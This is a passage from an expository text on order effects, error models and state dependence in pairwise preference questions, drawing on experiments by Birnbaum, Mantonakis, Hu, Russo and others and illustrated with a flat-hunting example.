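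Pairwise questions don't contain a number of this kind, but the first answer could have a similar effect. Suppose the agent first asks whether the woman would accept a journey 20 minutes longer to save £100 a month. She has never thought about it and says yes more or less at random. If she remembers that answer and treats it as her policy, she will keep choosing cheap, distant flats for the rest of the session. A researcher would find her answers highly consistent and might wrongly conclude that she had held this preference all along.

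### What the view predicts about order

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different orders of pairwise questions, so predictions about order are extrapolations from the theories. The simplest is that an earlier question changes how much weight a person gives to some attribute, and that she still uses the new weight when she answers the next question.

Suppose the woman scores flat A at 5 for closeness and 1 for cheapness, and flat C at 1 for closeness and 5 for cheapness. She gives closeness a weight of w and cheapness a weight of 1 − w. The difference in value between the flats is then

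u_A − u_C = (1 + 4w) − (5 − 4w) = 8w − 4

If w is 0.5, the flats are tied. If an earlier question about A and B has raised w to 0.55, A is worth 0.4 more to her than B, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she picks A 60% of the time. If an earlier question about B and C has lowered w to 0.45, she picks A 40% of the time. If flat A also has a garden worth an extra 3 to her, the same two weights give 97% and 93%. The order of the questions therefore changes her chance of picking A by 20 percentage points when the flats are closely matched, but by only about four when A is much better.

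The options must also involve a trade-off. If two flats are identical except that one costs £5 less, they are closely matched, but she will prefer the cheaper one however much or little she cares about money. When the trade-off is hard, a small change in what she cares about can change which flat is better for her. Fischhoff's account suggests that familiarity matters too. A student looking for her first flat may still be working out how much a short journey is worth to her, whereas someone who has moved house ten times has probably settled this, and one more question is unlikely to change her mind.

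The theories differ on which earlier question should matter most. Suppose the first question makes the woman think about her journey, the ninth makes her think about rent, and the tenth is a choice between A and C. Under query theory, she should lean towards C because rent should be uppermost in her mind. Under coherent arbitrariness, she should lean towards A because she has built all her answers around the first one. Constraint satisfaction could favour either flat, depending on how far her weights have shifted by then and how quickly they shift back.

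Even if people construct their preferences while answering, the order of questions need not have a lasting effect. Two groups might start with different considerations, but have thought about all the same ones by the fiftieth question and end up with the same preferences. Finding no drift caused by order would therefore be evidence against particular mechanisms, but wouldn't prove that the preferences existed beforehand.

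If people build preferences while answering, order effects should be largest for closely matched and unfamiliar options. But a person with fixed preferences would also make the most errors on these options, which is another practical difficulty in telling the two explanations apart.

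## How an experiment can separate noise, learning and drift

The simplest way to check whether someone has a stable preference is to ask her again. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people to choose between flats A and B, repeats the question a week later, and gets the same answer from 680 of them. If nobody's preference has changed and everyone has the same error rate e, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

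P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e²

With an error rate of 0.20, 68% of answers (0.64 + 0.04) would stay the same, so noise alone could explain all 320 changed answers. An error rate of 0.80 would fit too, but it would mean that people usually pick the flat they like less, so researchers assume that the error rate, e, is below one half.

The same result could come from people who make fewer errors but sometimes change their minds. Let q = 2e(1 − e) be the probability that two answers disagree when the preference has stayed the same, and let d be the probability that the preference has reversed during the week. After a reversal, two correct answers disagree, and so do two wrong ones, so

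P(disagree) = (1 − d)q + d(1 − q) = q + d(1 − 2q)

If e is 0.10, then q is 0.18, and 32% disagreement requires d to be 0.14 / 0.64, or about 22%. Other combinations fit equally well:

| Error rate e | Preferences that reversed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.10 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0 | 32% |

One retest can't separate noise from drift, even with a million people. The larger sample would make the 68% more precise but wouldn't show which row is right.

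### Asking twice in each session

*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes a way round this problem. The researcher asks each question twice in every session, with many other questions in between. True-and-error models assume that a person's underlying preference stays the same during a short session but may change between sessions. If her two answers in one session differ, one of them is therefore an error. She might have misread the question, forgotten a detail or pressed the wrong key. Birnbaum traces the idea to the error model that Lichtenstein and Slovic used in their work on preference reversals.

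If p is the probability that the woman prefers B in a given session, the probabilities of her pairs of answers are

P(A, then A) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

P(A, then B) = P(B, then A) = e(1 − e)

P(B, then B) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

The same equations describe many people who attend one session each, in which case p is the share of people who prefer B. Two of Birnbaum's invented examples show how much the pairs can reveal. In both, 60 out of 100 people choose B each time, so the overall shares are identical:

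| Two answers in one session | Everyone prefers B, e = 0.40 | 63% prefer B, e = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 16 | 30 |
| One of each | 48 | 20 |
| B both times | 36 | 50 |

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, apply the same reasoning to individuals. They imagine Jane and Joe choosing between two urns of 100 tickets each. The better urn has 90 tickets worth $96, five worth $14 and five worth $12. The worse urn has 85 worth $96, five worth $90 and ten worth $12. For any sum, the better urn gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, yet many people choose the worse one.

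Jane and Joe each face two versions of this choice in 20 blocks of questions. They pick the worse urn about equally often, Jane 13 times out of 40 and Joe 12, but only Joe's answers suggest that he sometimes preferred it. Jane's two answers conflict in nine blocks, which implies an error rate of 0.34. Someone who always preferred the better urn but made errors at that rate would pick the worse one twice in about 2.3 of the 20 blocks, and Jane does so in two. Joe's answers conflict in only four blocks, which implies an error rate of 0.11. At that rate, he would pick the worse urn twice by mistake in about one block in 80, but he does so in four blocks out of 20. Birnbaum and Bahra conclude that he really preferred the worse urn about 24% of the time. He may have preferred it at first and learned better during the study.

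The equations also predict that "A, then B" will be as common as "B, then A", because errors in either direction are equally likely. If 14 blocks show "A, then B" and two show the reverse, something other than random error has changed the answers. For example, the questions between the two askings may have pushed people towards B.

Repeating questions within a session and again after a delay lets us estimate drift, d. If answers disagree 32% of the time both within a session and a week apart, d is zero. If the rate is still 32% a week apart but only 18% within a session, d is about 22%. Some people seem to change their preferences. Birnbaum reports that individuals in his experiments with Bahra reversed all 20 of their choices between one block and another. Someone with fixed preferences and an error rate below one half would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing this in any given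 pair of blocks.

The model assumes that preferences stay the same within a session. This is its weak point, since supporters of construction think that a few questions can change them. If a preference changed between the first and second time a question was asked, the model would usually count the change as noise. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) calls the assumption of stable preferences a simplifying one. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* (Birnbaum and Quan, 2020) simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke assumptions of this kind, and found that the analysis could withstand certain violations.

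*Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) criticises two statistical tests that Birnbaum devised to detect changes in one person's answers during a study. It argues that the tests' false-alarm rate is unknown and that their results don't replicate within the same person. Birnbaum rejects both criticisms. The dispute matters less for an experiment with repeated questions and random assignment, because it doesn't have to rely on those tests.

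### Signs of learning and drift in repeated choices

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analysed the choices of 155 people who chose between the gambles in 50 pairs four times in one session, and of 28 people who did so for 75 pairs 12 times over three days. A person's answers to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time in the shorter experiment and 76.0% in the longer one. If preferences never changed, these figures would imply error rates of about 0.11 and 0.14.

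Agreement rose with practice, which suggests that the error rate was falling. Agreement was also lower when the two askings were further apart, which noise alone can't explain if practice is held constant. Birnbaum and Bahra had found the same decline in earlier experiments. To explain it, Birnbaum and Wan proposed that the weights people give to different considerations usually change in small steps, so someone's preferences today resemble yesterday's more than last month's.

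Plott's hypothesis predicts that practice will make answers more consistent, but Spicer and colleagues found no sign that practice brought people closer to choosing the gamble with the higher average payout. In the shorter experiment, people chose that gamble less often as they went on. They increasingly avoided the worst outcomes or the gambles most likely to produce them. Their answers may have become more consistent because they were discovering that they disliked risk, or because they were tired of weighing up fractions and settled on a simple rule.

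### Randomising the order

After ruling out noise, a researcher still has to find out whether the drift came from the questions or from something else, such as a rent increase or a bad night's sleep. Randomly assigning people to different question orders makes such events about equally common in each group, even if the researcher never learns of them.

Spicer and colleagues had each person answer the questions in two orders, so some repeats came in the same order and others in a different one. If the preceding questions affected people's answers, people should have answered more consistently when the order was the same. They didn't, and the statistical evidence against an effect was strong. This is a good reason to doubt that order has large, short-lived effects on choices between gambles. It is weaker evidence against lasting effects, because if the first round of questions had shaped someone's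 preferences for the rest of the experiment, she would have given consistent answers afterwards in either order. Finding such an effect requires comparing people who started with different questions.

A basic version of the experiment needs only three questions. Suppose flat A is close to work, flat B is large, and W, a weak option, is a damp, cramped basement an hour away. Two groups answer the same questions, but with the first two in a different order. A week later, everyone chooses between A and B again before answering anything else.

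| Group | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | First question a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-first | A–W | B–W | A–B | A–B |
| B-first | B–W | A–W | A–B | A–B |

By the third question, nearly everyone in both groups has picked A once, picked B once and rejected W twice. Both groups have seen the same flats equally often and are equally tired. If a larger share of one group then picks A, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the order of the first two questions must have caused the difference.

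Coherent arbitrariness suggests that more of the A-first group should pick A, and query theory suggests that more should pick B, so the researcher should test for a difference in either direction. Another version of the experiment could put several unrelated questions between questions 2 and 3. This should weaken any effect of recent thoughts, while an effect of the first choice might survive.

The researcher would also repeat the A–B question later in each session to estimate error rates. The main comparison should still use the first answer from each session, because the repeat comes after extra questions.

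### What each explanation predicts

In the table below, "same" means equal shares of the two groups pick A, apart from chance differences. Temporary construction means the sequence changes people's preferences for minutes or hours, while lasting construction means the change is still there a week later.

| Explanation | Groups on the first day | Groups a week later | One person's repeated answers |
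|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Same | Same | Disagree equally often within and between sessions |
| Learning | Same, unless people learn faster in one order | Same after enough practice | Disagree less often with practice |
| Temporary construction | Different | Same | Disagree more often between sessions |
| Lasting construction | Different | Different | Disagree about equally often within and between sessions |
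| Mood | Same | Same | Disagree more often between sessions |

Separating these explanations requires comparing both the groups and each person's repeated answers. If answers vary because of noise or mood, the groups should give the same answers. Moods usually last longer than a session, however, so mood should cause more disagreement between sessions than within them. Temporary construction should produce the same pattern in each person's answers as mood, but also a difference between the groups on the first day.

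Random assignment keeps mood from biasing the comparison only if the researcher runs both groups under the same conditions. If the A-first group came on a sunny Friday and the B-first group on a wet Monday, the weather could produce a difference that looked like an order effect.

Learning can also change a group's answers without changing anyone's preference. If 70% of people prefer A and the error rate is 0.30, 58% will pick A. If the error rate falls to 0.10, 66% will. Repeated questions would show that errors had become less common, whereas the two shares alone could suggest that some people had come to prefer A. Three questions are too few to test Plott's hypothesis. Both groups would need to answer a long series of further questions, with A–B repeated at intervals.

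The results could also fall between two rows. Suppose 60% of the A-first group and 50% of the B-first group pick A on the first day, and a week later the shares are 57% and 53%. The effect may have partly faded for everyone, or it may have lasted for some people and disappeared for others. The averages can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Measuring the advantage of a favourite

In a longer survey, options become favourites and lose that position as the questions continue. The researcher can estimate whether being the favourite helps an option by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

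P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u_i − u_j + γ(F_i − F_j)]))

F is 1 for the current favourite and 0 for every other option. γ measures how much being the favourite helps an option beyond its own value, and is zero if it makes no difference. Sports statisticians use a similar term for home advantage. The manual for *Package {BradleyTerry2}*, a program for fitting these models, includes a baseball example that codes the home team as 1 and the visitors as 0.

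The researcher has to define the favourite before looking at the results. In the three-question experiment, A and B have each won once by the time they meet, so the favourite could be the flat that won first. The difference in the formula is then u_A − u_B + γ for the A-first group and u_A − u_B − γ for the B-first group. If 60% of the A-first group and 50% of the B-first group pick A, the differences are 0.41 and 0, so γ is about 0.20 and flat A is worth about 0.20 more than B. A negative γ would mean the more recent winner had the advantage.

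In an ordinary survey, where nobody controls which option becomes the favourite, the estimate of γ can be badly wrong. An option that has won before is likely to win again simply because the person likes it. Suppose that half of a group picks A over B 80% of the time, the other half picks A 20% of the time, and no answer affects another. Among people who picked A the first time, 68% will pick it the second time, compared with 32% of those who first picked B. An analyst who assumed that everyone had the same values would estimate γ at about 0.75, although its true value is zero.

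Economists have studied this problem. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, observes that women who have had a job are more likely to have one later. Working may have changed them or their circumstances, for instance by giving them skills that employers pay for. Heckman calls this true state dependence. Alternatively, some women may always have been more likely to work, for reasons missing from the data. Such differences between people, which economists call heterogeneity, can look like state dependence even when there is none.

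Heckman illustrates the difference by imagining that each woman draws a ball from her own urn every year and works if it is red. If some urns contain more red balls than others, women who drew red last year will be more likely to draw it this year, even if drawing a ball changes nothing. If all the urns start identical, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls, the earlier draw itself affects the next one. In another version, someone swaps part of each urn's contents at random every year, whatever the woman drew. Her recent draws then help predict her next one, but older draws help less the further back they are. A slowly changing mood would leave a similar pattern in answers about flats.

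One remedy is to estimate a separate set of values for each person, which requires many answers from each. This may not be enough if those values drift for reasons unrelated to the questions. In a study of women's employment, Heckman found that unmeasured differences between women changed over time. After he allowed for this, past employment still affected later employment for women beyond their childbearing years, but methods that handled the differences badly had greatly overstated the effect.

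Studies of shopping face the same difficulty. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that shoppers were more likely to buy a brand they had bought before, even after flexible adjustments for differences in taste. Such estimates also depend on what a researcher assumes about purchases made before the data begin. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, showed that popular ways of handling these earlier purchases can bias the results even when the records cover a fairly long period. They found that the estimated effect of past purchases can be off by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5.

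The three-question experiment randomises which flat wins first. People who love short journeys are about as common in the A-first group as in the B-first group, so a difference between the groups can't be due to their existing tastes. The researcher doesn't need to measure those tastes or know what happened before the experiment.

This protection applies only if the analyst groups people by the order they were given, not by what they chose. A few people will pick W over A, perhaps by mistake. Dropping them would mostly remove people who don't much like A, and a similar selection artefact has affected studies of whether choosing something makes people like it more. The analyst should keep them in, although this will slightly understate the effect of winning first. Making W a clearly worse flat keeps their number small.

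### Memory, fatigue and position order

People who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent or to save effort. This makes them look more accurate within a session than they are, so the model's estimate of drift includes ordinary errors. Suppose the true error rate is 0.20 and nobody's preference changes, but a third of people repeat their first answer when the question comes up again in the same session. Only 21% of answer pairs within a session will disagree. If people have forgotten their answers a week later, 32% of pairs from different sessions will disagree, and the formula will put the share of reversed preferences at about 19%.

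Filler questions make people less likely to remember their earlier answers. In one experiment, Birnbaum and Bahra put at least 107 other questions between any two appearances of the same question, and held the two sessions a week apart. A flat with a garden and a blue front door is easier to remember than a gamble that differs from others by a few dollars, so 107 questions might not be enough for flats.

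Memory can also make a temporary effect look lasting. If the order leads more of the A-first group to pick A on the first day, and people repeat that answer from memory a week later, the groups will still differ after their preferences have gone back to what they were. The researcher could check this by adding two groups who answer A–W and B–W in opposite orders on the first day but don't compare A with B until the following week, so they have no earlier A–B answer to remember. If these groups still differed, the sequence itself would have had a lasting effect.

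Fatigue is less of a problem in the basic comparison, because both groups reach the A–B question at the same point. Suppose 60% of people in each group prefer A. With an error rate of 0.10, 58% of each group will pick it. If fatigue raises the error rate to 0.30, 54% will. The share falls equally in both groups unless one order is more tiring than the other. Fatigue could also make people less consistent towards the end of a long session and more consistent at the start of the next, so an analyst should estimate a separate error rate for each part of a session.

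The left-right position of the options needs to be randomised separately from the order of the questions. Suppose the software always puts the flat from the previous question on the left. The A-first group has just seen B, so B appears on the left of their A–B question, while A appears on the left for the B-first group. If people find the two flats equally attractive but favour the left-hand one as though it were worth an extra 0.3, 43% of the A-first group and 57% of the B-first group will pick A. This 15-point difference would look like an effect of question order, but putting A on the left for half of each group would remove it. The researcher can also add a term to the model for the left-hand option. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) covers such adjustments.

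Birnbaum describes a scheme in which the two options switch sides when a question is repeated, so a person has to press the opposite button to give the same answer. Someone who always presses the left button without reading will contradict herself every time, but would look perfectly consistent if the sides stayed the same.

### How many people the experiment needs

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect of order. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for, while limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that pick A, the number of people needed in each group is about

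n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% target. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 385 people per group, and between 50% and 55% about 1,560. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Errors make these differences between answers smaller than the differences between the underlying preferences. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other prefer A, and the error rate is 0.20, then 50% and 56% will pick A. The researcher needs about 1,080 people per group to detect that six-point difference. Closely matched flats produce the most errors, so they are not always the best choice for an experiment.

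The delayed retest usually requires an even larger sample, because some people won't come back and any effect will probably have weakened. If a fifth of the participants drop out, the study needs about 480 people per group at the start to finish with 385. If one question order makes people more likely to drop out, those who return may no longer be comparable between groups, so the researcher should compare the groups' dropout rates.

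Suppose the difference has shrunk from ten points to five by the second session. An experiment with 385 people per group has less than a 30% chance of detecting a five-point difference, so a result that is statistically significant on the first day but not a week later doesn't show that the order had only a temporary effect. The researcher should estimate how much the difference has changed and report the uncertainty in that estimate.

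### What the results would leave open

The order could affect many people even if the two groups choose A equally often. Suppose the first comparison sways 20% of people and the latest comparison sways another 20%. In the A-first group, the order would push the first 20% towards A and the other 20% towards B. In the B-first group, these effects would be reversed. Equal shares of the two groups could then pick A even though 40% of people are sensitive to the order. Comparing repeats in the same order with repeats in different orders, as Spicer and colleagues did, could reveal these people if the effect is temporary, because their answers would change when the order did.

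The estimated error rate doesn't establish that people who answer inconsistently have a preference. If everyone has a stable preference and an error rate of 0.20, a person's two answers to the same question agree 68% of the time. The same is true if 36% of people always give the same answer and the other 64% have no preference and guess. Asking a third time doesn't help, since 52% of people would give the same answer all three times in either case. If people were asked four times, 41% would give the same answer every time in the first case and 44% in the second. A researcher would need a large sample to detect that difference, and participants would have to answer the same question four times without remembering their earlier answers.

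A person can also return to an earlier answer without having preferred it all along. Suppose the woman picks A when a researcher first asks her about A and B, picks B after a series of other comparisons, and picks A again a week later. She may have preferred A throughout and been briefly distracted by thoughts of space, or she may have remembered her first answer. She may also have had no settled preference at any point. The question came first both times she chose A, so she may have started from the same thoughts and formed the same preference twice.

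Her answer in the middle could even be the better guide to where she would be happy, because the other comparisons may have made her notice that she needed a second bedroom, which she had forgotten by the following week. An experiment can show that the order changed her answer and how long the change lasted, but someone still has to decide which answer to act on.

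## Whether an early favourite gains an advantage in later comparisons

Someone who looks at options one after another usually has a favourite before she has seen them all. If she sticks with that favourite whenever she is unsure which option is better, the order of the options can affect her final choice even when they are all equally good. In 2009, the marketing researcher Antonia Mantonakis and her colleagues outlined a simple account of this effect, now known as the pairwise-competition model.

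### The pairwise-competition model

Suppose the woman looking for a flat views four equally good flats in one afternoon. The first becomes her favourite because she has nothing to compare it with. She compares the second with what she remembers of the first, and the winner becomes her favourite. She then compares that flat with the third, and the winner with the fourth. The favourite has an advantage, with a 70% chance of winning each comparison.

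The first flat has to win three comparisons to be her final choice, so its chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The second has to beat the first and then win two more, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 15%. The third has a chance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. The fourth has to win only once, so its chance is 30%. If order made no difference, each flat would have a 25% chance. The first exceeds that because it benefits from being the favourite, and the fourth does because it has no later rivals.

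| Number of options | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Each, if order made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | – | – | – | 50% |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | – | – | 33% |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | – | 25% |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% | 20% |

Psychologists call an advantage for the first option a primacy effect and an advantage for the last a recency effect. In this example, the last option does worse than chance when there are two or three options and better than chance when there are four or five. If the γ term added earlier to the Bradley–Terry model represents the favourite's advantage, a favourite that wins 70% of comparisons with equally good options has a γ of about 0.85.

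### Tasting the same wine five times

In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) recruited 142 people in Ontario to taste local wines. They randomly assigned each person to taste two, three, four or five samples. The samples were supposedly different wines made from the same grape, but each person's were all the same wine. People had about 25 seconds for each sample and chose their favourite at the end.

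With two samples, about 70% of people chose the first. The first sample was also more popular than the second and third in every longer sequence. With four or five samples, the last one was more popular than the two or three before it. This advantage came from the 69 people who scored higher on a wine questionnaire. About 30% of them chose the last sample in the longer sequences. The other 73 people favoured the first sample but not the last.

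Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that the knowledgeable tasters kept looking for a better wine until the end, while the others compared less thoroughly as the number of samples grew. They say the model fits almost perfectly if a favourite tasted third wins 75% of its later comparisons and one tasted fourth wins 80%. But they chose these numbers after seeing the results, and some groups were very small. For example, only 13 knowledgeable people tasted two samples. The model also predicts that knowledgeable people will slightly favour the last of three samples, which the researchers didn't find.

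The effect of order is easy to see because all the samples were the same wine. But someone who can't tell two samples apart may name the first just to give an answer, without liking it more. The experiment therefore shows that order can influence a choice, but not that it changed how much anyone liked the wine.

### When the first or last option gains

Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned the verbal model into a formula and simulated it under 96 sets of conditions. They call the tendency to stay with the current favourite choice inertia. With probability π, a person keeps her favourite however good the new option is. Otherwise she compares their qualities, Q, so the chance that the new option wins is

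P(new option wins) = (1 − π) × Q_new / (Q_new + Q_old)

The fraction on the right is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q in place of exp(u). If the options are equally good, the fraction is one half, so a π of 0.4 gives the new option the 30% chance used above.

Starting as the favourite does not help without inertia. If π is zero and four flats are equally good, each flat has a 50% chance of winning any comparison it is in. The first flat then has a 12.5% chance of being the final choice, because it must win three comparisons, while the last has a 50% chance. If π is 0.9, the first has an 86% chance and the last has a 5% chance. Mantonakis and colleagues attributed the first wine's success to a "first-is-best bias," but Canic and Pachur show that the model produces this bias only with inertia.

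The length of the sequence matters too. With 20 equally good options and a π of 0.4, the first has about a 0.1% chance of winning and the last still has a 30% chance, compared with 5% each if the winner were picked at random. When the options differ in quality, however, the last gains less and the first gains more. By the end of a long sequence, the person has probably already seen a very good option, so an average new one is unlikely to replace it.

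Canic and Pachur suggest that experts have less inertia, which would explain why knowledgeable tasters often chose the last wine. But the results for short sequences don't fit this explanation well. In the model, the first of two equally good samples has a (1 + π)/2 chance of being chosen, where π measures inertia, so people with less inertia should choose it less often. Mantonakis and colleagues found that knowledgeable tasters chose it more often. The groups were small, so this could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat expertise simply as low inertia.

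Inertia also reduces a much better newcomer's chances more than the γ term does. Suppose a new flat is worth 2 more than the favourite on the Bradley–Terry scale. Without any advantage for the favourite, the new flat would win 88% of the time. If the γ term gives the favourite a bonus of 0.85, the new flat still wins 76% of the time. If the chooser instead has an inertia of 0.4, the new flat wins only 53% of the time, because she often doesn't consider it. Both models match the results for identical wines, so telling them apart requires options that differ in quality.

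### Hidden comparisons that change values

A person could also come to value an option more each time it wins a comparison. In *Order matters*, Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020) tested this idea with 92 people in Paris. The participants first rated how much they liked items such as snacks, films and music albums. In each later trial, they looked through three to six items one at a time and then chose a favourite. At the end, they received one of the items they had chosen.

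The researchers varied how easily people could look at the items again. In the first experiment, each item disappeared behind a mask and stayed hidden during the choice. In the second, people could uncover the items again one at a time, but did so in only 12% of trials. In the third, all the items were visible when people chose.

People's chance of choosing the item they had rated highest fell for each place later it appeared, by 1.5 percentage points in the first experiment and 2 points in the second. Moving that item from first place to fifth would therefore lower that chance by about 6 to 8 points. The item's position had no significant effect when people could see all the items at the end.

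Hu and colleagues explained this with a model in which people silently compare each new item with the best one so far. The winner's value rises by a small bonus, δ, and the loser's falls by the same amount. In the version that fitted best, the first item also gets a bonus for coming first. A top-rated item therefore gets five bonuses if it comes first of five, one for its position and four for its wins, but only one if it comes last.

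They compared this model with several others. In one, order made no difference. In another, early items gained an advantage regardless of their quality, as they might if people remembered them better. In a third, people discarded the loser of each comparison without changing how they valued any item, much like the pairwise-competition model with no inertia. This model predicts that a good item does better when it comes late, because it has fewer chances to lose by accident, but the results showed the opposite. The model with bonuses gave the best account of an estimated 63% of people in the first experiment and 76% in the second. The model with no order effect was clearly the best in the third experiment.

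The estimated bonus, δ, was small. On the simulated rating scale of 0 to 100, it was 0.59 points in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second. In the first experiment, one comparison between two equally liked items would open a gap of 1.18 points, enough to raise the winner's chance in a later choice between them from 50% to about 52%. The researchers inferred the comparisons from the final choices rather than observing them directly, and they acknowledge that this evidence is indirect.

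### Interpreting new information in the leader's favour

An early favourite can also change how people interpret what they learn next. Suppose the letting agent tells the woman that flat A is closer to work than flat C, then describes the two kitchens. She is already leaning towards A, so she may decide that its kitchen is cosy rather than cramped. Researchers call this predecisional information distortion, because it happens before the person has chosen.

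In *Predecisional distortion of product information*, Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998) described two hypothetical brands to people one attribute at a time. People interpreted each new attribute in favour of whichever brand they preferred so far, even when nobody had asked them to choose. This distortion was about twice as large as the better-known distortion that follows a decision.

Researchers can use this tendency to influence the final choice. Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006), in *Leader-Driven Primacy*, made a brand the early leader by presenting its most favourable information first. This made people more likely to choose that brand when the two brands were equally attractive and, in a second study, when one was inferior. In a third study, the researchers reduced the effect by getting people to consider each brand as a whole.

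Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, measured the distortion more precisely. In one of their problems, gamble A offered a larger prize than gamble B ($32 against $20) but a higher chance of losing money (23% against 12%). The gambles differed less on the remaining facts. Everyone saw the same five facts, but the researchers randomly chose whether the prizes or the chances of losing came first. A control group rated the same facts with different gamble labels each time, so that neither gamble could become a favourite.

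The people who were choosing rated the later facts as about 0.4 points more favourable to the early leader on a nine-point scale. The effect on their final choices was much larger. It corresponds to 68% of people choosing the option favoured by the first fact when the two options would otherwise be equally popular. Just over half of this effect on choices came through the distorted ratings. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the distortion, which increased when people could still see the earlier facts.

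*Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015), a review of this research, concluded that changing the order of the information typically moves the share choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points, and sometimes more. If people are randomly assigned to the two orders, this implies that at least 20% to 30% of them would have chosen differently in the other order. The share could be higher, since some people may have switched in the opposite direction.

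The evidence from individual experiments is sometimes weaker. Russo and Chaxel (2010), in *How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness*, asked students to choose between two beach resorts using five neutral descriptions. Among students who saw no advertising, 49% chose Club Zephyr. Others also watched a commercial for each resort, and Zephyr's was the more appealing. Zephyr was chosen by 68% of those who watched the commercials before reading the descriptions and 52% of those who watched them afterwards. The difference between the two orders was only marginally significant, although students who saw the commercials first also distorted the descriptions about twice as much. They rated the commercials as no more important to their choice than the other group did, which suggests that they hadn't noticed this indirect influence.

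People may even choose something they had previously judged worse. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2007) describes an experiment in which people rated restaurants on features such as atmosphere and parking. Two weeks later, Russo, Carlson and Meloy began with information that favoured the restaurant each person had ranked lower, and people tended to choose it (*Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, 2006). Some people would have changed their minds over two weeks anyway, so the effect of order is the difference between how often people chose that restaurant and how often they would have chosen it if the information had not been reordered.

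Distortion can help the leader, harm its rivals or do both. DeKay reports that the two effects were about equal when people chose between two flats, backpacks or dry cleaners. In *Biased Predecisional Processing of Leading and Nonleading Alternatives* (Blanchard, Carlson and Meloy, 2014), people chose among six restaurants. They were too generous to the leader, roughly fair to the second-placed restaurant, and harsher the lower a restaurant ranked below that. The researchers had asked them to rank all six after every new piece of information, which people rarely do in everyday life.

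A favourite can keep some of this advantage after another option replaces it. *Benefits leader reversion* describes shoppers who preferred one product until they learned the prices, then switched to a cheaper one. They still interpreted new information in favour of their original favourite, and returned to it more often than they would have if they had fully given it up.

An early favourite does not always gain an advantage. DeKay notes that physicians choosing between diagnoses were either influenced more by the later information or unaffected by order. He suspects this was partly because the researchers asked more questions about the later information, which may have made it seem more important. In another experiment, distortion disappeared when people studied detailed descriptions of the attributes before they began choosing. This fits the view that people are easiest to influence when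 they haven't yet decided what they think of an attribute, though it could also mean that the participants had discovered their preferences beforehand. Paying people to be accurate did not eliminate the distortion.

### The direction of comparison

A later option can gain an advantage for a different reason. In 1989, Houston, Sherman and Baker argued that people compare a new option with the previous one by going through the new option's features. Shared features cancel out, and features found only in the new option get the most weight.

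Suppose a woman views flat A and then flat B. Both are noisy, but A has a balcony and B has a garden. She will notice that B has a garden and A doesn't, but she will be less likely to think of A's balcony, so B seems better. Now suppose both flats have a garden, but A is damp and B is noisy. She will notice that B is noisy and A isn't, so A seems better. On this account, the later option seems better when the options differ in their good features and worse when they differ in their bad ones.

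Koh found a similar pattern with music in 1967. People tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts but the first of two unpleasant ones. Simple loyalty to an early favourite doesn't explain this, because it should help the first excerpt in both cases. The feature account doesn't explain why people preferred the first wine either, since identical samples have no distinguishing features. People could be comparing features and also favouring the current leader. In 2003, Bruine de Bruin and Keren extended the direction-of-comparison account to longer sequences through repeated pairwise comparisons, which Mantonakis and colleagues later included in their model.

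The wording of a question can also determine the direction of comparison. In a 1996 study by Wänke, interviewers varied both the wording of their questions and which option they named first. Answers depended on which option the wording invited people to compare with the other, but not on word order alone. This is limited evidence, because only one of the study's three choices was about preferences. Still, a researcher who asks "Is flat B better than flat A?" should expect a different bias from one who asks "Which flat do you prefer?" This bias can occur even in the first question a person answers.

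### From the order of options to the order of questions

Most of these experiments changed the order of the options, or of the facts about them, and then measured one final choice. In a series of pairwise questions, people choose each time, often with full descriptions of both options in front of them. Hu and colleagues' third experiment suggests that appearing early may matter much less under those conditions.

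An early favourite could gain an advantage if it keeps reappearing, as it does in software that compares each winner with a new item. Someone choosing a flat might then judge every new one a little too harshly. This is an extrapolation from the research on distortion. Miller and colleagues gave people four decisions in succession and found that distortion decreased but was still present in the fourth. Each decision involved a different pair of options, so the study doesn't show whether a favourite from one decision gains an advantage in the next.

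Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because the same items appeared in several choices. The small bonus from hidden comparisons did not carry over from one choice to the next. When the researchers added a separate bonus for the item a person actually chose, the model fitted better if this bonus lasted for the rest of the experiment. This bonus was about 25 points in the first experiment and 14 in the second, compared with less than half a point for a hidden comparison.

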